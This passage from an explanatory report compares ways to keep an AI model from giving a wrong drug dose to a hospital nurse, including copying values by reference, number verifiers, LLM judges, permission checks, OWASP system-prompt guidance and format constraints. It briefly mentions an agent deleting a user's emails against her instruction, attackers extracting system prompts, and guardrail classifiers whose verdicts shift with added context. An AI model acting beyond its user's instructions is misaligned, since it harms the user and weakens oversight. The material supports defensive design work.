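SymGen doesn't stop the model from writing facts directly. If the model adds "twice a day" after the inserted daily dose, the nurse reads an instruction to give 80 mg a day, even though the inserted number came from the record. This may help explain why SymGen did not clearly make whole texts more accurate. In a test that included altered biographies of scientists, answers to questions about the generated texts were correct 71.8% of the time with SymGen and 69.1% without it. With two worked examples in the prompt, the figures were 78.6% and 79.3%.

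A stricter version copies whole passages. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) applies one such system, VerbatimRAG, to research papers. VerbatimRAG returns only text that appears word for word in a source document, so it cannot add a made-up sentence, but it can select an unhelpful one or omit the line about kidney disease.

The researchers marked the most relevant words in 100 passages and compared them with each model's selections. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of selected words that were relevant with the share of relevant words that the model selected. The best model scored 53.6 out of 100, and the best general-purpose language model scored 48.7. The test used only 20 questions, and the researchers describe their markings as partly subjective. Selecting text from a dose table would probably be easier than selecting it from a research paper, but the low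 scores show that a model can copy text exactly and still often select irrelevant words or miss relevant ones.

### Checking the answer before the nurse sees it

A program can also check a number after the model writes it, by comparing it with the record. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes such a system. The model attaches an identifier that links each number to a stored claim, which contains the official value, its unit and what it refers to. A verifier looks up the claim and compares the two numbers, and the display marks the model's number as verified if they match under a stated policy.

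The policy determines what counts as a match. If it allows rounding to whole numbers, "6%" matches an official growth figure of 5.7%. Solatorio suggests that data providers may require exact equality for clinical doses. The system treats a number as unverified if it has no identifier, has a false one or fails the comparison. The display software adds the verification mark, so the model can't produce one by writing "verified" in its reply.

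Solatorio proves that every verified number matches a stored claim under the policy. But the number may come from the wrong claim, and the stored value may be a typing error. By default, an unverified "80 mg" still appears on the screen, but without a verification mark. The hospital could block unverified numbers, but that would also block correct ones that the model didn't link to a claim.

Simpler checks search for the model's words in the source. *VERGE* (2026), a system that finds symptoms of colorectal cancer in clinical notes, uses exact matching and several looser similarity measures. It then checks whether the note records that the patient has the symptom now, because matching text can't establish that. For example, a note that reads "no rectal bleeding" contains the words "rectal bleeding". Similarly, a search for "80 mg" would succeed if the Velmarin entry read "the previous dose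 of 80 mg is withdrawn". That search would also miss the error in "14 tablets".

A second language model can handle variations in wording. *VeriFact* (2025) compares clinical text with a patient's records and labels each statement "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed". It can assess statements that require a clinician's interpretation of several documents, which exact matching can't do. But its labels are probabilistic too, because a model assigns them.

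*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how stable such verdicts are. Five models, three of them built for this purpose, labeled requests and replies as safe or unsafe. Adding harmless Wikipedia passages that a search had returned for the request, with the request and reply unchanged, altered 10.9% of the verdicts on requests and 8.4% of those on replies, even at temperature zero. Of the altered verdicts on requests, 72% went from right to wrong, as did 64% of a hand-checked sample of 150 altered verdicts on replies.

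One passage caused most of the effect, and neither more reasoning nor a prompt that warned about the added context helped much. These models judged safety, not agreement with a record, so the rates don't directly apply to the hospital. Their sensitivity to added text still matters, because a model that checks an answer against the records has to take those records as input.

A judge can be useful even if it misses some errors. If the assistant gives the wrong dose 1.1% of the time and the judge misses 32% of those errors, as GPT-4o did with ungrounded answers in the early FACTS tests, about 0.35% of answers would give the nurse a wrong dose. This assumes that the two models fail independently. If both learned 80 mg from similar training text, the judge may be most likely to miss the same errors that the assistant makes. Entailment models have already shown a similar weakness, failing to detect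 answers from memory.

### Checking permissions before an action takes effect

Software outside the model carries out an agent's requests, such as "delete this email" or "enter this dose in the chart", so the hospital can add a check there. The software reads the request, looks up what the nurse is allowed to do, and either runs the action or refuses. An email tool that required a click before each deletion would have protected Summer Yue's inbox whether or not the agent still had her instruction.

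The check guarantees that a forbidden action can't take effect through that tool. It doesn't cover other routes, such as a general command line that can reach the same files. It also can't establish whether a permitted action is sensible. A nurse may be allowed to record a 40 mg dose, but the agent acting for the nurse could enter it in the wrong patient's chart.

It matters who writes the check. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write database commands for a fictional university. Six rules applied, including a limit of five advisees per instructor. When the prompt did not mention the rules, none of the 60 commands checked them. When the prompt listed them, the results were:

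- 40 commands skipped a forbidden change without reporting an error.
- 15 checked the rule and raised an error if the change would break it.
- 4 had no check.
- 1 reply was empty.

The instruction therefore raised the share of commands with some kind of check from zero to 92%. But many of those checks could fail when two programs act at once. If an instructor has four advisees and two programs each try to add one, both count four and go ahead, and the instructor ends up with six. Only one of the 60 commands used the database's general protection against this problem. Kalumin and Deshpande inspected the commands but didn't measure how often such clashes would occur. They argue that the database should hold the rules and enforce them on every change, whoever or whatever writes the command.

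### The 40 mg question in a combined system

The hospital can combine most of these mechanisms. Suppose its records have separate entries for Velmarin tablets, with a daily dose of 40 mg, and a Velmarin injection, with a daily dose of 15 mg. The nurse asks for the daily dose of the tablets.

1. The search returns both entries, after the software has confirmed that they are current and that she may read them.
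2. A grammar allows the model to produce only the identifier of one of these entries with the name of a field, or "no record found".
3. Code inserts the stored value into a fixed sentence, along with the entry's name and edition.
4. A second program compares the drug, dose and unit on the screen with the register.
5. If the nurse asks the assistant to enter the dose in a chart, the software checks her permissions and waits for her to confirm the patient and the dose.

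The model never writes a digit, so it cannot display the 80 mg figure stored in its weights. With the instruction alone, that answer had a probability of 1.1%. In this design, it can appear only if the software has a fault or a record contains the wrong number.

Other errors can still get through. The model may choose the injection's entry, and the nurse would see 15 mg with an accurate citation. At GPT-4's error rate in the basketball test, about 48 of every 10,000 daily doses would come from the wrong field, though a current model with a short record might do much better. If someone typed 400 mg into the record, it would pass every step. If the nurse misspells the name and the search fails, she gets "no record found" instead of a dose, which is safer than 80 mg but doesn't help her treat the patient.

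The fixed sentence also limits the assistant, which can't explain whether to crush the tablet unless the record has a field for that. If the hospital lets the model add its own advice, the model could again write "twice a day". A model used as a judge could check for such additions, but it couldn't guarantee catching them all.

| Mechanism | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
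| Constrained decoding | A finished reply has a permitted form | A dose field can contain 80, or the model can choose the wrong entry |
| Access control on retrieval | Entries marked as unapproved stay out of the prompt | The model can answer 80 mg from its training, or the search can miss the right entry |
| Copying by reference | The inserted number matches the chosen field | The field can be the wrong one, or the added text can change the meaning |
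| Exact-match check | A verified number equals the stored value it cites | The check can miss "14 tablets" and pass a typing error in the record |
| Second model as judge | Nothing with certainty, though it can catch many errors | The judge can miss an error or change its verdict when the context changes |
| Permission check | A forbidden action can't take effect through the checked tool | A permitted action can be the wrong one |

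### System prompts as security controls and as evidence

*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from a list of risks published by the software security non-profit OWASP, advises operators not to use the system prompt as a security control. Decisions about who may see or do what must be made outside the model, in a way that is "deterministic, auditable". Where an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents, each with only the access its task requires.

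OWASP also recommends keeping passwords and permission rules out of the system prompt, because attackers can often extract the text or work out its rules from the model's replies. If a bank's prompt contains a daily transfer limit of $5,000, the bank may be relying on the model to enforce it, which is a greater danger than a customer discovering the limit.

This argument is strong for permissions, where an attacker will look for the one message that gets past the instruction. OWASP's broader advice is to avoid controlling behaviour through the system prompt where possible. That is less useful for matters such as tone, because there may be no external program that can control them.

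*Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) argues that an auditor who approves a system based on its prompt certifies what the developer intended, not how the system performs. A provider could write a prompt that satisfies a regulator and fine-tune the model to behave differently.

Dated versions of a system prompt can show who changed an instruction, when and why, which helps an investigator after an incident. In 2025, for example, xAI traced false claims by its chatbot Grok about a "white genocide" to an unauthorised change in the system prompt. Neumann and colleagues want such records to include test results showing how reliably each instruction works. They want operators to repeat these tests after every change. The tests should also measure unnecessary refusals.

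For each inserted dose, the combined system's log can show the hospital's auditor which entries were in the prompt, which field the model chose and which edition supplied the number. This satisfies a rule that the dose must come from the record, which a matching citation could not do. The log doesn't show whether the model chose the right field, so the auditor still has to compare a sample of answers with the questions.

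### Whether strict formats lower answer quality

Lee and colleagues tested whether hard constraints make models worse at the task itself, using science questions, competition mathematics and logic puzzles. Models answered freely, then with a request for a format such as JSON or XML, and then with the same request enforced by a mask. The table shows average accuracy, with the changes in percentage points.

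| Model | Free answer | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron3-nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
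| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the six open models at the top of the table, most of the loss came from asking for the format, before any mask applied. A rule in the system prompt therefore causes most of the loss without guaranteeing the format. The three newest commercial models lost nothing when asked for a format. GPT-5.4-nano did badly only when the software enforced formats other than JSON. Its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59.4 points with enforced XML, compared with 2.7 when the prompt only requested it.

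Nguyen and colleagues' results are more favourable to masking. In their tests of eleven open models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and expected format were the same. They counted a right answer in an unreadable format as wrong, so masking could raise the score by repairing the format, whereas Lee and colleagues tried to recover such answers before scoring them. The proof also treats the model's reasoning as fixed, but a mask that covers the reasoning can change it. Nguyen and colleagues' scoring is probably more relevant to the hospital, whose software can't use an unreadable reply.

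Both studies support letting the model reason freely before it fills in the form. In a writing test, Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points when it had to write directly in LaTeX, a typesetting format, but only 0.5 when it wrote normally first and then converted the text. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) found that switching the mask on too early cut reasoning short and lowered results on school mathematics by more than 30%, while waiting until the model had finished reasoning avoided the problem.

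How much a required format hurts performance also depends on the rest of the prompt. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, combined a requested format with a persona and a sense of urgency in programming tasks. In the GPT-4o family, the combination lowered the share of problems solved by 3 to 12 percentage points more than expected from the separate effects. The GPT-4.1 family was resistant to this effect, and o3-mini did better with a structured format. The hospital should therefore test the format with its full system prompt, on the model it plans to use.

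### Rules that code cannot express

A program can enforce only what someone can define for it. The hospital can list approved entries, but it has no formula for judging whether an answer is relevant, whether its tone suits a worried relative, or whether a question is too ambiguous to answer. A model can apply an instruction such as "if the nurse's question could refer to two different drugs, ask which one she means" to cases nobody listed in advance. Such an instruction is easy to write and may prevent more wrong doses than another exact-match check.

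Substitutes for such rules tend to be crude. A filter that blocks replies containing "80 mg" would also block "80 mg is no longer the approved dose", a warning a nurse may need. Constraints can also disable a safeguard. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains that an active JSON grammar can prevent a model from requesting a tool, because the request doesn't fit the grammar. If this stops the assistant from searching the records, the hospital gets a correctly formatted answer based on the model's training rather than the records.

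Code can also have bugs. It might read the wrong column of the register and treat every withdrawn entry as approved. Such a bug is usually easier to reproduce than a model's occasional error, and it normally stays fixed. But until someone fixes it, it can affect every nurse who asks about those drugs.

Many of the hard checks also depend on the model following instructions. Solatorio's verifier can approve a number only if the model has linked it to a claim. He expects better prompts, training or constrained decoding to make models do this more often. If the assistant links only 60% of its correct doses, a display that blocks everything unverified will hide the other 40%, and nurses may start looking for the dose elsewhere.
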